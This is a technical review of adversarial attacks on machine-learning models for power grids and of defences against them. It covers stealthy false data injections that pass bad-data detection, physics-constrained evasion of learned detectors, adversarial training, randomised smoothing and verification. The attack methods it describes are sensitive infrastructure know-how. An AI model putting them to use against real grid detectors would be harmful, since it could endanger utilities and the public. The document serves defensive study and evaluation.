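Hoque and colleagues simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid. Crude falsification, in which an attacker alters readings without knowing the grid's layout, raised the average residual to 0.068, about 17 times the average for both unaltered readings and stealthy injections. With a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, a detector that used only the residuals caught 99 per cent of the crude attacks and 7 per cent of the stealthy ones. Attackers with partial knowledge of the layout were the easiest to detect because their injections were large but still inconsistent.

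The norm budget remains useful in some cases. Some models use data that never pass through state estimation, such as raw waveforms or network traffic, so inconsistent readings can reach them. Hoque and colleagues also point out that an attack that can make any change within a budget bounds the damage that realistic attacks within that budget could do. The bound does not cover realistic attacks that exceed the budget.

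### Size is a poor measure of harm

Forecasting models have no residual check of this kind, but their inputs still have to be plausible. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) describes an attack on a neural network that predicts German day-ahead electricity prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of load, wind and solar generation. An industrial plant then uses the predictions to decide when to run. The attack is an iterative version of FGSM that limits the size of the changes, but it can still produce solar generation at night and negative load. Kortmann and Cramer remove these values afterwards because anyone who looked at the data would notice them.

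That repair makes the attack harder to spot, but it also undoes some of the changes the search found, so part of the search is wasted. A model trained on the unrepaired output would learn partly from impossible examples that show sunshine at night.

They also found that the financial harm depended on the direction of the change as well as its size. If a forecast is wrong by the same amount all day, the cheapest hours stay the same, so the plant's schedule need not change. A smaller error that swaps cheap and expensive hours can cost money. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, flexible operation kept about 90 per cent of its financial advantage over constant production.

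The size limit can even conflict with the attacker's goal in false data injection. Someone who falsifies meter readings usually wants a large error in the estimated state, whereas an image attacker wants the smallest change that works.

### Limits on physics, access and time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, replaced the image assumption with three limits on an attacker of a physical system. The falsified readings must obey the system's physical laws, expressed as linear equations or inequalities. The attacker can see and change only the meters under their control and has no access to the operator's model. The attacker must also finish calculating the false readings before the next sample is due.

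To keep the altered readings consistent with the physical limit, the search follows the gradient for some readings at each step and calculates the others from the balance equations. For meters the attacker cannot see, the search tries many plausible values from historical data and looks for a change that works with most of them.

On the three-bus grid, the stealthy changes an attacker can make depend on which meters they control. An attacker who controls only P12 cannot make any, because every change there breaks the balance. One who controls P12 and P23 can make any change of the form (−t, 0, +t), but no other stealthy change. One who controls all three meters can choose two changes freely and has to calculate the third.

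Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid of 39 buses. The operator's neural network used the flows on 46 lines to distinguish genuine from falsified readings with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The attacker began with stealthy injections and added a further consistent change to hide them from the neural network. The results below are for an attacker under all three limits.

| Meters under the attacker's control | Falsified records that the network caught | Time to compute the attack |
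|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4% | 0.13 s |
| 13 | 4.3% | 0.21 s |
| 15 | 28.1% | 0.16 s |

More meters did not always help the attacker, which Li and colleagues attribute to the different physical constraints in each case. All three times fit easily within the 2 to 4 seconds between SCADA samples. They are longer than the 0.033 seconds between samples from a phasor measurement unit that reports 30 times a second, although faster hardware could narrow the gap.

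For comparison, Li and colleagues ran an earlier method that uses a neural network to reshape adversarial examples until they resemble normal data. The learned detector caught none of these examples, but more than 90 per cent of them still violated the physical constraints, so bad-data detection would have removed those. If the experiment had tested attacks only against the learned detector, this method would have looked like the strongest.

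The simulated grid was probably easy to attack. If the state estimator used only the 46 line flows to find 38 unknown angles, the readings had to pass just eight independent checks, so an attacker who controlled any ten meters could change readings without being detected. Hoque and colleagues use about 2.7 readings per unknown in their more detailed simulation and describe this as typical of the figures reported for utilities. With that many readings, an attacker would need to control more meters or choose them carefully. Li and colleagues left evaluating defences to future work.

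### What later work has added

Zhang and colleagues describe several studies that add conditions to the attack. Some limit both the number of meters the attacker may falsify and the size of the change. One study attacked a learned controller that disconnects customers when voltage drops, and required the altered inputs to stay within limits on load and voltage. Another combined power balance, power limits, stealthiness and the attacker's objective in one problem. Each added condition makes the attack harder to compute, and at some operating points there may be no attack that satisfies them all.

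Physical and operational constraints on grid data can help the defender. Zhang and colleagues report one study in which power balance, power limits and bad-data detection made models for security assessment harder to attack. (Security here means the grid's ability to withstand a disturbance.) Venzke and colleagues calculated how far an input could move before the model's answer changed. Accounting for power balance changed this distance at some operating points, but had no effect once the limits on generation and load were also included. The protection these constraints provide seems to depend on the task and on which limits a study already includes.

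Nothing in the mathematics of adversarial training requires a norm budget. The inner search can run over shifts in the grid's state instead of arbitrary changes in the readings:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over c ∈ C of L( f_w(x + Hc), y ) ]

Here C is the set of shifts that the attacker can produce, and every altered input x + Hc passes the residual check of the DC model. A designer can express limited access by keeping only the shifts for which Hc is zero at the protected meters. However, the designer needs a correct H. When an operator opens a line, H changes, and so does the set of stealthy attacks, so training would have to cover the layouts that the grid uses.

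### A feasible attack on 14 buses

Hoque and colleagues tried this kind of training. They simulated 1,200 normal states of a 14-bus grid and 1,200 with stealthy injections, and trained a random forest on 70 per cent of them to tell the two apart. Because the injections leave no residual, the forest had to distinguish them some other way, presumably by how unusual the falsified states were for this grid.

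The attacker then looked for shifts c that the forest would classify as normal. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the attacker used an evolution strategy, which generates random variations of a candidate, keeps the one that fools the detector best and repeats. After eight generations, macro-F1 had fallen from 0.97 to 0.33.

A detector that labels everything normal scores 0.33 on equal numbers of normal and attacked records. If the test set kept the equal split of the full data, a score of 0.33 means the forest had effectively stopped detecting attacks. However, the search formula sets a maximum for the shift but no minimum. Some of the successful evasions may therefore have been shifts close to zero, which would evade detection but do no harm.

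The second test is more informative because the attacker had to produce a fixed, meaningful error in the estimated state and could adjust only the rest of the injection. Some branches also had no meters, which made changes easier to hide and gave the detector less data. The evasion reduced the forest's recall to 0.26, so the forest missed about three in four attacks.

Hoque and colleagues then added feasible injections to the training data, including evasions found by the search. Recall under attack rose to 0.53, so the retrained detector still missed almost half of the attacks, and clean macro-F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

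They write that feasible training was materially better than "naive" adversarial training but give no figure for the latter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from respecting physics and how much from seeing more attacks. They repeated the clean test over 15 random splits and got an average of 0.951 and a maximum of 0.960, so the 0.97 in the main result is slightly above every split. They report no such range for the evasion or the recovery. All of these results use the simplified DC model rather than the full alternating-current equations.

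### Why training recovered only part of the loss

Hoque and colleagues explain this only by remarking that "the feasible set is physics, not noise". One interpretation is that a model can learn to ignore small random changes around a record, but a feasible injection replaces one valid state of the grid with another. On the three-bus grid, the injection (−0.5, 0, +0.5) produces the readings (−0.2, 0.5, 0.7), which could also be the true readings on a day when a generator at bus 2 supplies 90 MW. If such days occur, a detector that sees only these readings cannot distinguish the true record from the false one, so catching the attack means raising a false alarm on the real event.

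If this explanation is right, adversarial training helps against injections that make the grid appear to be in an unusual state, but fails when the false state is an ordinary one. It would also explain the fall in macro-F1 on clean data, because some of the states the model newly treats as suspicious would be genuine. Fixing the problem would require more information, such as readings from a protected meter at bus 2 or a record of what the generator was doing.

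A simpler explanation is that the training set contained too few evasions. The state of a 14-bus grid has 13 free angles, and a few thousand examples cover that space thinly. The standard procedure computes new attacks after every model update, whereas adding evasions found against the old forest leaves weaknesses that a new search may find. If the reported recall of 0.53 was measured on old evasions, it could be lower on new ones. The model may also contribute, since each test in a decision tree uses one reading and the evidence here is mostly in combinations of readings.

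Repeated rounds of attack and retraining would help distinguish between these explanations. If recall kept rising, the first training set was too small. If recall levelled off while false alarms increased, the genuine and falsified states probably overlap. The difference matters because more computing time could make up for a shortage of examples but could not remove an overlap.

### Training against several attack types at once

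A designer who does not know which kind of attack to expect can include several. On the three-bus grid, one set might contain independent errors of up to 0.2 p.u. on each meter, to cover crude falsification, and another might contain all stealthy injections that shift an angle by up to 0.05 radians. If S₁ to S_K are the sets of allowed changes, the objective becomes

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over k of max over δ ∈ S_k of L( f_w(x + δ), y ) ]

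For each record, the program runs one search per set and trains on the most damaging result, which concentrates training on whichever attack is currently strongest. It can instead average the losses over the sets, but this can leave the model poorly defended against one type of attack if it does well on the others.

Either version multiplies the work of the inner search. Two ten-step searches need twenty extra gradients per weight update. Running only one search, chosen at random, avoids most of this extra work, but the model then sees each attack type less often. The model also has to give the same answer over a larger set of inputs, which tends to reduce accuracy on clean data further. Hoque and colleagues already lost 0.05 of macro-F1 with a single attack type. Training still doesn't cover attacks outside the chosen sets.

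The closest grid experiments do not quite test this. Song and colleagues trained separate networks on FGSM and PGD rather than one network on both, although their PGD-trained network also resisted universal perturbations, which were absent from its training data. Hoque and colleagues trained on a mix of ordinary feasible injections and evasions found by the search, but both belong to the same set of attacks.

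*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies of connected industrial equipment, mentions a few related results. One grid method, which trains a convolutional network on data with added random noise, kept 94.06 per cent accuracy under false data injection combined with FGSM, although its training included neither attack. What appears to be the same method dropped to between 84 and 86 per cent when the perturbation reached 0.2. Outside the grid, an ensemble form of adversarial training kept accuracy above 99 per cent but required complex models and more computation.

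These scattered figures do not show whether one grid model can resist both crude and stealthy falsification. An experiment would need to report recall for each type separately, because a model can have a good average and still fail completely on one of them. In an example the review gives from network intrusion detection, a detector's score fell from 98.09 per cent to 43.6 per cent on one family of artificially generated attacks.

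### How common simplified threat models are

Of the 28 studies in Alsaidlani and colleagues' review that examine attacks, 14 consider only white-box attackers, six only black-box attackers and five only grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge of the model. The remaining three tried more than one assumption, and just one of them compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same model.

The review covers water treatment, factories and general network traffic as well as grids, so its percentages are only a rough guide to grid research. Only one of the 28 studies concerns false data injection, although that attack has a large literature. This is probably because the search terms required both adversarial machine learning and industrial systems. The percentages also describe only how much the attacker knows about the model, and a black-box study can still alter readings in ways that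 no grid would produce.

Most of the studies use static attacks such as FGSM, which do not change their strategy while they run. One exception tested attacks under realistic conditions, in a laboratory system with a real industrial controller and simulated water tanks. The altered network messages had to remain valid under the communication protocol and keep their malicious effect. One search method evaded the detector with all of its reconnaissance messages and 81 per cent of those that misused control functions, but only 21 per cent of those that injected false data. A single success rate measured without the protocol's constraints would not have shown these differences.

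Alsaidlani and colleagues propose a minimum standard for attack assumptions in each task. For state estimation, the attacker should know how the sensors relate to one another and which physical laws the readings obey, but need not know the model. For intrusion detection, the attacker should see network traffic and the detector's output, but not its gradients. For a learned controller, the attacker should only need to interact with the system and observe its responses.

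They recommend that white-box studies describe their results as a theoretical upper bound on vulnerability. That is sound advice as far as the attacker's knowledge of the model is concerned, but the bound covers only the changes that the study allows. On the three-bus grid, a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.2 could not produce the injection (−0.5, 0, +0.5), even with full knowledge of the detector.

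## What do certified defences guarantee on a grid?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters a model's output. A test result, by contrast, covers only the attacks that the researchers ran. In Song and colleagues' voltage stability experiments, for instance, the FGSM-trained network resisted FGSM but not PGD. Even if it had resisted PGD, it might still have failed against another attack.

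A certificate holds against any attack whose changes stay within the stated set, even if the attacker knows everything about the model or uses a search method that nobody has invented yet.

A certificate guarantees that a model's output stays the same on nearby records, which is useful only if the original output was correct. If a model misclassifies a clean record and that output is certified, it makes the same mistake on every nearby record. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test records that a model both classifies correctly and certifies up to a given distance.

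### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into one with a certificate. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for a random forest as well as for a neural network.

1. The program makes many copies of a record x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in each copy.
2. It runs the classifier on all the copies and counts the answers.
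3. It returns the most common answer, A. This vote is the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to the vote rather than to the original model.
4. It estimates pA, the probability that a noisy copy receives the answer A, and pB, the probability of the second most common answer.
5. It computes a radius R from σ, pA and pB.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the radius for Gaussian noise, a result he credits to Cohen and colleagues:

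R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The smoothed classifier outputs A for every altered record x + δ where the change δ has Euclidean length at most R.

The formula follows from a limit on how far an attacker can move the votes. A change δ to the input shifts all the noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the distributions of copies before and after the shift overlap heavily, and most of the votes stay the same. The change can move Φ⁻¹ of any answer's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(pA) for the leading answer falls by that amount and Φ⁻¹(pB) for the second answer rises by it, so the two become equally likely when 2‖δ‖/σ equals Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

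Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a realistic model, so the program estimates it from the votes. According to Voráček, the usual practice is to draw 100,000 copies, take a lower bound on pA that fails with probability at most 0.001, and replace pB with 1 − pA. The radius then becomes σΦ⁻¹(pA). The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. A detector that certified a new window every half second could issue up to about 170 invalid certificates a day on average, though an invalid certificate does harm only if an attacker exploits that record.

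The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower bound on pA is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

### The certificate on three buses

Consider a classifier that labels the three-bus grid secure or insecure from the flows P12, P13 and P23. The true readings are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and σ is 0.1 p.u. Suppose that 99 per cent of the noisy copies come out as secure and 1 per cent as insecure. Then

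R = 0.05 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.233 p.u.

The stealthy injection (−0.2, 0, +0.2) has length √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.283, which is outside the radius, so the certificate does not cover it and the attack might succeed or fail. The certificate does cover a change of −0.2 to P12 alone, which lies within the radius, but bad-data detection would already catch that change, so it rarely reaches the classifier.

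Adding noise may not extend the guarantee to cover the injection, because it usually lowers pA. A σ of 0.122 would be enough if pA stayed at 0.99, but how far pA falls depends on the classifier. Suppose a flat surface separates secure readings from insecure ones, at a distance d from the record. Then pA equals Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) equals d for any σ.

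| σ (p.u.) | R if pA stayed at 0.99 | pA with a flat boundary | R with a flat boundary | Copies in which P23 changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.99 | 0.233 | 2% |
| 0.15 | 0.349 | 0.94 | 0.233 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 0.465 | 0.88 | 0.233 | 16% |
| 0.30 | 0.698 | 0.78 | 0.233 | 25% |

The last column indicates what the classifier has to tolerate. At σ = 0.20, the noise is as large as the flow on the third line, and the power appears to run the other way in about one noisy copy in six. Most trained classifiers have curved decision boundaries, so more noise can raise or lower their certified radius.

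Measurements from computer networks fall between the two cases. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certified detectors built on large language models that read a description of network traffic. For one model, quadrupling the noise σ from 0.25 to 1.00 roughly doubled the median radius, from 0.456 to 0.958, while the accuracy of the vote fell from 82 to 78 per cent. Certified accuracy at a small radius of 0.05 rose from 76 to 79 per cent at σ = 0.50, then fell to 67 per cent at σ = 1.00.

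The certified radius is also measured differently from the budgets in grid studies, which limit the change to each reading. If an attacker can change each of d readings by up to ε, the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√d. For three readings and a budget of 0.2 p.u., that is 0.346 p.u., which already exceeds the radius in the example. The stability classifier of Song and colleagues takes 3,900 voltages, so the same budget allows a length of up to 12.5 p.u. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would need a σ of about 3.3 p.u., more than three times the nominal voltage, and noise that large would obscure any single reading.

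### Bounding the output of a network

A second family of certification methods analyses a trained neural network directly. These methods compute a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a given set. If every output in that range gives the same answer, the answer is certified for the whole set, and the result does not depend on a random sample.

A very small network illustrates the available methods. It computes the mismatch u = P12 + P23 − P13 and passes it to two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common building block of such networks. The units compute h₁ = max(0, u) and h₂ = max(0, −u). The network adds their outputs and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 0.05 p.u. An operator might want proof that ordinary errors of up to 0.01 p.u. on each meter cannot trigger the alarm when the true readings balance.

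Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes the range of each quantity separately. The mismatch lies between −0.03 and 0.03, so each unit lies between 0 and 0.03, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.06. The upper bound exceeds the threshold, so the proof fails. The alarm is impossible, because the two units cannot both be positive, but interval arithmetic ignores this dependence.

A convex relaxation keeps some of this information. Over the range in question, h₁ is at most (u + 0.03)/2 and h₂ is at most (0.03 − u)/2. Adding these limits cancels u and leaves 0.03, which is below the threshold and completes the proof. The bound is exact here, but in a deep network small overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

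Exact verification removes the overestimate by treating each unit as either on or off. This makes verification a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Each additional unit can double the number of combinations the solver has to consider.

### From 9 buses to 793

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) say they were the first to apply exact verification to power systems. Their networks classify an operating point as safe or unsafe from data such as generation and load. Some check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component, and others whether it would settle again after a small disturbance. For a point classified as safe, a solver minimises the score for "safe" minus the score for "unsafe" over all inputs within ε of that point. If the minimum is above zero, no adversarial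 example exists in that region. Otherwise the solver returns an input that changes the classification.

They demonstrated the method on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. To keep the programs solvable, they tightened the bounds on each unit and set many of the network's weights to zero. On the 9-bus grid they also retrained the network on the adversarial examples the solver found, which improved its accuracy and robustness.

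When an operating point lies close to the real security limit, altering it can make it truly unsafe, and the network is then correct to classify it as unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore recompute the true label of each altered point before they count it as an adversarial example. The same issue limits any certificate on a grid, because a certified radius that extends past the real limit would guarantee a wrong answer for some genuine states.

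Later work mostly relies on relaxations, which scale better. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a tool that first computes linear bounds over the whole input set. If these are too loose, it splits the set into parts and bounds each part separately. Graphics processors can handle many parts in parallel.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used bounds of this kind on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their neural networks approximate optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to run the generators while keeping voltages, line currents and generator outputs within limits. The group had earlier solved a mixed-integer program at every training step, which was slow and scaled poorly. The new method computes linear bounds on the worst violation over the whole range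 of loads and adds them to the training loss.

Training against a linear bound resembles adversarial training, except that the bound replaces the inner search. PGD searches for a damaging input but may miss the worst one, so it tends to underestimate the possible damage. A linear bound can only overestimate it, so the trained network's worst case cannot be worse than the bound, though training against an overestimate may reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

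The network's output determined how much Giraud and colleagues could verify. A network that predicts generator settings needs a separate power-flow solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state, and the verifier cannot carry bounds through a solver that iterates until it converges. A network that predicts the voltage at every bus avoids the solver, because currents and powers follow from the voltages by multiplication and addition. Each limit then depends on only a few voltages, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the output. But a network with this larger output takes longer to train and has looser bounds, and its predicted voltages may not match the actual load exactly. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 per cent across the system.

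Giraud and colleagues say they are the first to verify all operational constraints of large networks of this type. Verification here means a guaranteed upper bound on how far each constraint could be violated, and that bound may be above zero.

They also describe the guarantee as covering adversarial inputs. That is true of the load data the network receives. But if an attacker falsifies those data, the network returns settings that suit the false load, and the certificate does not cover what happens when generators apply those settings to the real load. Protection against falsified readings would require a bound on the difference between the false and real loads.

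### Smoothing an intrusion detector

Hoque and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to their random forest detector. Under an attack that queries the detector and adapts to its outputs, the undefended forest had a macro-F1 of 0.67. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 raised this to 0.80. Adversarial training reached 0.82 against the same kind of attack, so these results show no performance advantage for smoothing.

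They warn that the 0.80 is an empirical score, not a certified one. Smoothing gives each window its own radius, so a certified score would have required computing the radius for every test window and counting only the correct answers whose radius covers the attack budget.

A rough calculation suggests the count would have been low. The attacker could change each of the 22 physical features by up to 0.10 standard deviations, for a total change of length up to 0.47. If the smoothing noise uses the same units, 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of at most 0.38, and certifying 0.47 would take about five million unanimous votes.

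The smoothed detector also raised false alarms on 9.1 per cent of normal windows. At two windows a second, that would be more than 15,000 false alarms a day. Hoque and colleagues attribute the rate to smoothing and say that operators would have to weigh it against their analysts' workload. However, their unsmoothed forest had a recall of 0.91 for normal windows on one shuffled split, so it already labelled about 9 per cent of them as attacks. It is hard to tell how much smoothing added to the false alarm rate without both rates from the same test windows.

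### Noise only where the attacker can act

Standard smoothing adds the same noise to every input, including those that no attacker can reach. To avoid this in network intrusion detection, Li divided the features of a traffic record into those that an attacker sets directly (such as ports and the size of outgoing packets), those that an attacker influences indirectly, and those that the other computer determines. Li's method adds noise only to the first group and certifies only against changes to that group. The radius formula still holds because the proof works for any subset of the inputs.

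On one data set, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 76 per cent with this targeted method and 4 per cent with the standard method, which adds noise to every feature. Most of that gap arose because the model had been trained on records with noise in the first group of features only. When Li trained a separate model with noise on every feature, the standard method reached 57 per cent, and on a second data set it reached 99 per cent, against 82 per cent for the targeted method.

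Models trained without noise mostly had poor certificates, however Li distributed the noise. He also tried uneven noise, with a small amount on the features outside the attacker's direct control, and the results differed by at most two percentage points. A grid classifier probably has to be trained on the same noise that the vote will use. Restricting the noise to unprotected meters makes the certificate fit the threat better but may not make it much larger.

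Some entries in Li's records can only be on or off, as can a circuit breaker on a grid. Li scales these flags to 0 and 1 and reports certified accuracy at radii of up to 0.15. An attacker who flips a flag makes a change of length 1, which lies outside those radii, though Li treats this gap as a sign that the certificate is cautious. A rigorous certificate would need a different kind of noise for such entries, which Li leaves to future work.

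The other difficulty is that features depend on one another. Li notes that real traffic occupies only part of the ball his certificate covers. The guarantee still holds, but some of the radius is wasted on records that could not occur. Power flows obey much stricter relations than traffic statistics do, so the waste is likely to be greater on a grid.

### A certificate for feasible injections

A certificate does not have to cover a ball around the readings. A verifier can instead search over the shifts c in the voltage angles that produce stealthy injections Hc:

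min over c ∈ C of [ y₁(z + Hc) − y₂(z + Hc) ]

Here z is the record, C is again the set of shifts the attacker can make, y₁ is the network's score for its current answer and y₂ is its score for the alternative. If the minimum is positive, no injection in C changes the answer. Because Hc is linear in c, the problem is still a mixed-integer linear program of the kind that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis solved, as long as linear limits define C. On the three-bus grid, a limit of 0.05 radians on each angle covers both (−0.2, 0, +0.2) and (−0.5, 0, +0.5), and excludes every set of readings that fails the balance check.

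Smoothing can work in the same way if the noise is added to the angles. With σ = 0.01 radians and the same votes as before, the radius is 0.0233 radians, which covers the 0.02 radian shift that produces the injection (−0.2, 0, +0.2). The noise in the copies is 0.10 p.u. on P12 and P13 and 0.14 p.u. on P23, similar to the earlier example, but the flows now balance in every copy. The votes might well be less favourable, since each copy looks like a genuine state of the grid rather than a noisy measurement.

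Any such certificate depends on H, so each new grid layout needs a new proof. Under the full alternating-current equations, the injection is not linear in the shift, so the verifier must also bound the power-flow equations. This seems possible for some quantities, because Giraud and colleagues' method for voltage-based networks already bounds currents and powers.

Some of the parts needed to certify a detector against feasible injections therefore exist. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's framework accepts extra constraints on the inputs, but it certifies security classifiers rather than false-data detectors. Hoque and colleagues built both a smoothing defence and stealthy injections but did not combine them. They smoothed the detector on a data set without a grid layout and left certified defences to future work.

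These certificates also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to attackers who corrupt training records as well as the input. The defender sets separate limits on the number of corrupted records, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the input. The method can combine such limits without a new manual proof for each case, which might make it useful for grids, but it does not handle power-flow constraints.

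Certification poses a more basic problem for detectors of false data. A stability classifier should give the same answer before and after a stealthy injection, because the real grid has not changed, but a detector should change its answer from "normal" to "attack". If the smoothed detector labels the true readings (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) as normal with a radius of 0.0233 radians, the certificate guarantees that it will also label the falsified readings (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) as normal and so miss the attack.

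A useful certificate for a detector must start from a record that already contains an attack and prove that further changes cannot hide it. Li's threat model begins with malicious traffic for this reason. On a grid, however, one possible change is the exact reverse of the injection, which restores the true readings, and a detector should classify those as normal. The set C must therefore exclude shifts that leave the falsified state too close to the true one to do harm, and someone who knows the grid has to decide how close that is.

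## What happens when attackers adapt or combine cyber and physical attacks?

Few grid models have a certificate, so most evidence that a defence works comes from tests, and how demanding a test is depends on the attack it uses. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs the attack around it. Grid monitoring runs continuously for years, which gives such an attacker plenty of time. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a task force report for the IEEE Power & Energy Society, warn that an intruder can watch a detector for a long time and learn how it responds. They class adversarial training as a static defence, because the model and its decision boundary don't change once it is in use.

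### How a weak test makes a model look robust

FGSM and PGD can fail to find a damaging change within the budget if the gradient of the loss is zero or misleading, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a detector rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 p.u. before classifying it. A tiny change to a reading of 0.22 p.u. leaves the rounded value at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the reading. But adding 0.04 would raise the rounded value to 0.3 and might change the detector's classification.

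A random forest's output changes in jumps because its trees compare readings with fixed thresholds. Hoque and colleagues tested four attacks on their forest, which had a macro-F1 of 0.96 on unaltered data. Each attacker could change a feature by up to 0.10 standard deviations. The first tried random changes and checked them against the forest. The second used PGD to compute changes on a substitute neural network, then applied them to the forest. The third, the adaptive attacker, queried the forest and adjusted the changes to its decision boundary. The fourth did the same but could alter network features as well as physical ones.

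| Attack | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1 after adversarial training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Transferred PGD | 0.80 | 0.90 | 63% |
| Adaptive, physical features | 0.67 | 0.82 | 52% |
| Adaptive, physical and network features | 0.34 | 0.55 | 34% |

PGD did no more damage than random changes, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. Testing only PGD would have suggested that an attack lowers the undefended forest's macro-F1 by 0.16, but an attacker who adapts can lower it by 0.29.

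Adversarial training helped in every row, but it recovered a smaller share of the loss as the attack grew stronger. The defended scores may also be too high, because the adaptive attacker may have reused changes found on the old forest instead of searching again after the forest was retrained. The paper does not make clear which happened.

A plausible explanation for the large drop in the last row is that the forest relied most on two network traffic features: the number of packets in a window and their total length. An attacker limited to physical features could not change either.

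Hoque and colleagues caution that none of these four attackers is realistic. The attackers edit the detector's inputs directly, whereas a real intruder could influence a feature such as the packet count only indirectly. The data set also includes no grid layout, so the physical values cannot be checked against one. The scores are meant as bounds on real attacks, but only the worst change within the budget gives a bound, and a trial-and-error search may not find that change.

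Macro-F1 also doesn't measure how much of an attack's effect is lost when the attacker adapts it to avoid detection. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, existing studies of injections that must fool both bad-data detection and a learned detector find that injections altered to escape more often usually keep less of their original effect on the grid. A detector that misses half of the adapted attacks may therefore still reduce the harm they do.

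### What each source of data can reveal

Combining network traffic with physical measurements makes attacks easier to detect when attackers don't adapt. In Hoque and colleagues' shuffled tests, macro-F1 was 0.77 with physical features alone, 0.85 with network features alone and 0.96 with both. But some attacks leave little trace in one of the two data sources, and some leave none in either.

The same researchers examined real traffic in IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC-104), a standard protocol that carries commands and measurements between control centres and substations. Each message has headers, which identify the devices and message type, and a payload, which holds the reported or commanded values. The detector used only header features. It classified 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained an attack, and raised false alarms on 2.4 per cent of the normal windows, or about six in an eight-hour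 shift.

The detector caught 98 per cent of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87 per cent of those in which an attacker replayed old messages. Both attacks change the structure or timing of the traffic. It caught far fewer of the windows with attacks that change values: 35 per cent when an intruder altered messages in transit, 32 per cent when a device posed as another, and 11 per cent when only the value changed.

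Even 11 per cent is well above the 2.4 per cent that random alarms would achieve, so the headers hold faint traces of these attacks, probably of how the intruder delivered them. None of the attacks used a type of command that was absent from normal traffic, and only the in-transit attack produced a noticeably unusual mix of commands.

The detector's confidence was below 0.7 for between 91 and 96 per cent of the value attacks it missed, so an operator could check low-confidence windows against the physical measurements. Excluding these windows raised macro-F1 on the rest only from 0.75 to 0.79.

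Hoque and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a simulated 14-bus grid, where they knew the true state. They set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal records, and the measured rate was close to 6 per cent. The table gives recall for each kind of attack.

| Data the detector reads | Altered message structure | Crude false readings | Stealthy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
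| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals from state estimation | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The network features here are simulated, so the first column is only a consistency check. The more important result is in the last column, where the recall of 0.06 equals the false-alarm rate, so the detectors found stealthy injections no more often than random alarms would have.

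### Why retraining cannot help when the information is missing

Let s stand for the data that a detector reads and f_w for the detector with weights w. If an attack leaves the distribution of s unchanged, then

P( f_w(s) = alarm | attack ) = P( f_w(s) = alarm | normal )

for every choice of w. The left side is the recall and the right side is the false-alarm rate. Adversarial training changes only w, so it cannot separate the two. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both equally. A stealthy injection a = Hc leaves the residual exactly as it was, so a detector that reads only residuals falls under this equation however long it trains.

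The argument depends on what s contains. The forest in the feasible-attack experiments on the same grid used the full set of meter readings instead, and it detected most stealthy injections until the attacker optimized against it. The claim that an attack "escapes all three views" therefore applies only to network features and residuals, and the remedy is to give the detector other data.

### Tests on the estimated state

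A stealthy injection must change the estimated state to achieve its purpose. Hoque and colleagues built two tests that monitor this change and simulated them using the full alternating-current equations. In the simulations, an attacker shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without triggering bad-data detection. The chi-square statistic, which sums the squared residuals weighted by meter accuracy, averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack.

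The first test forecasts the next value of an estimated angle from its recent level and trend, adds up the forecast errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A sudden shift produces a large error at once, but if the attacker introduces the shift slowly, the forecast adapts to the false trend and the errors stay small.

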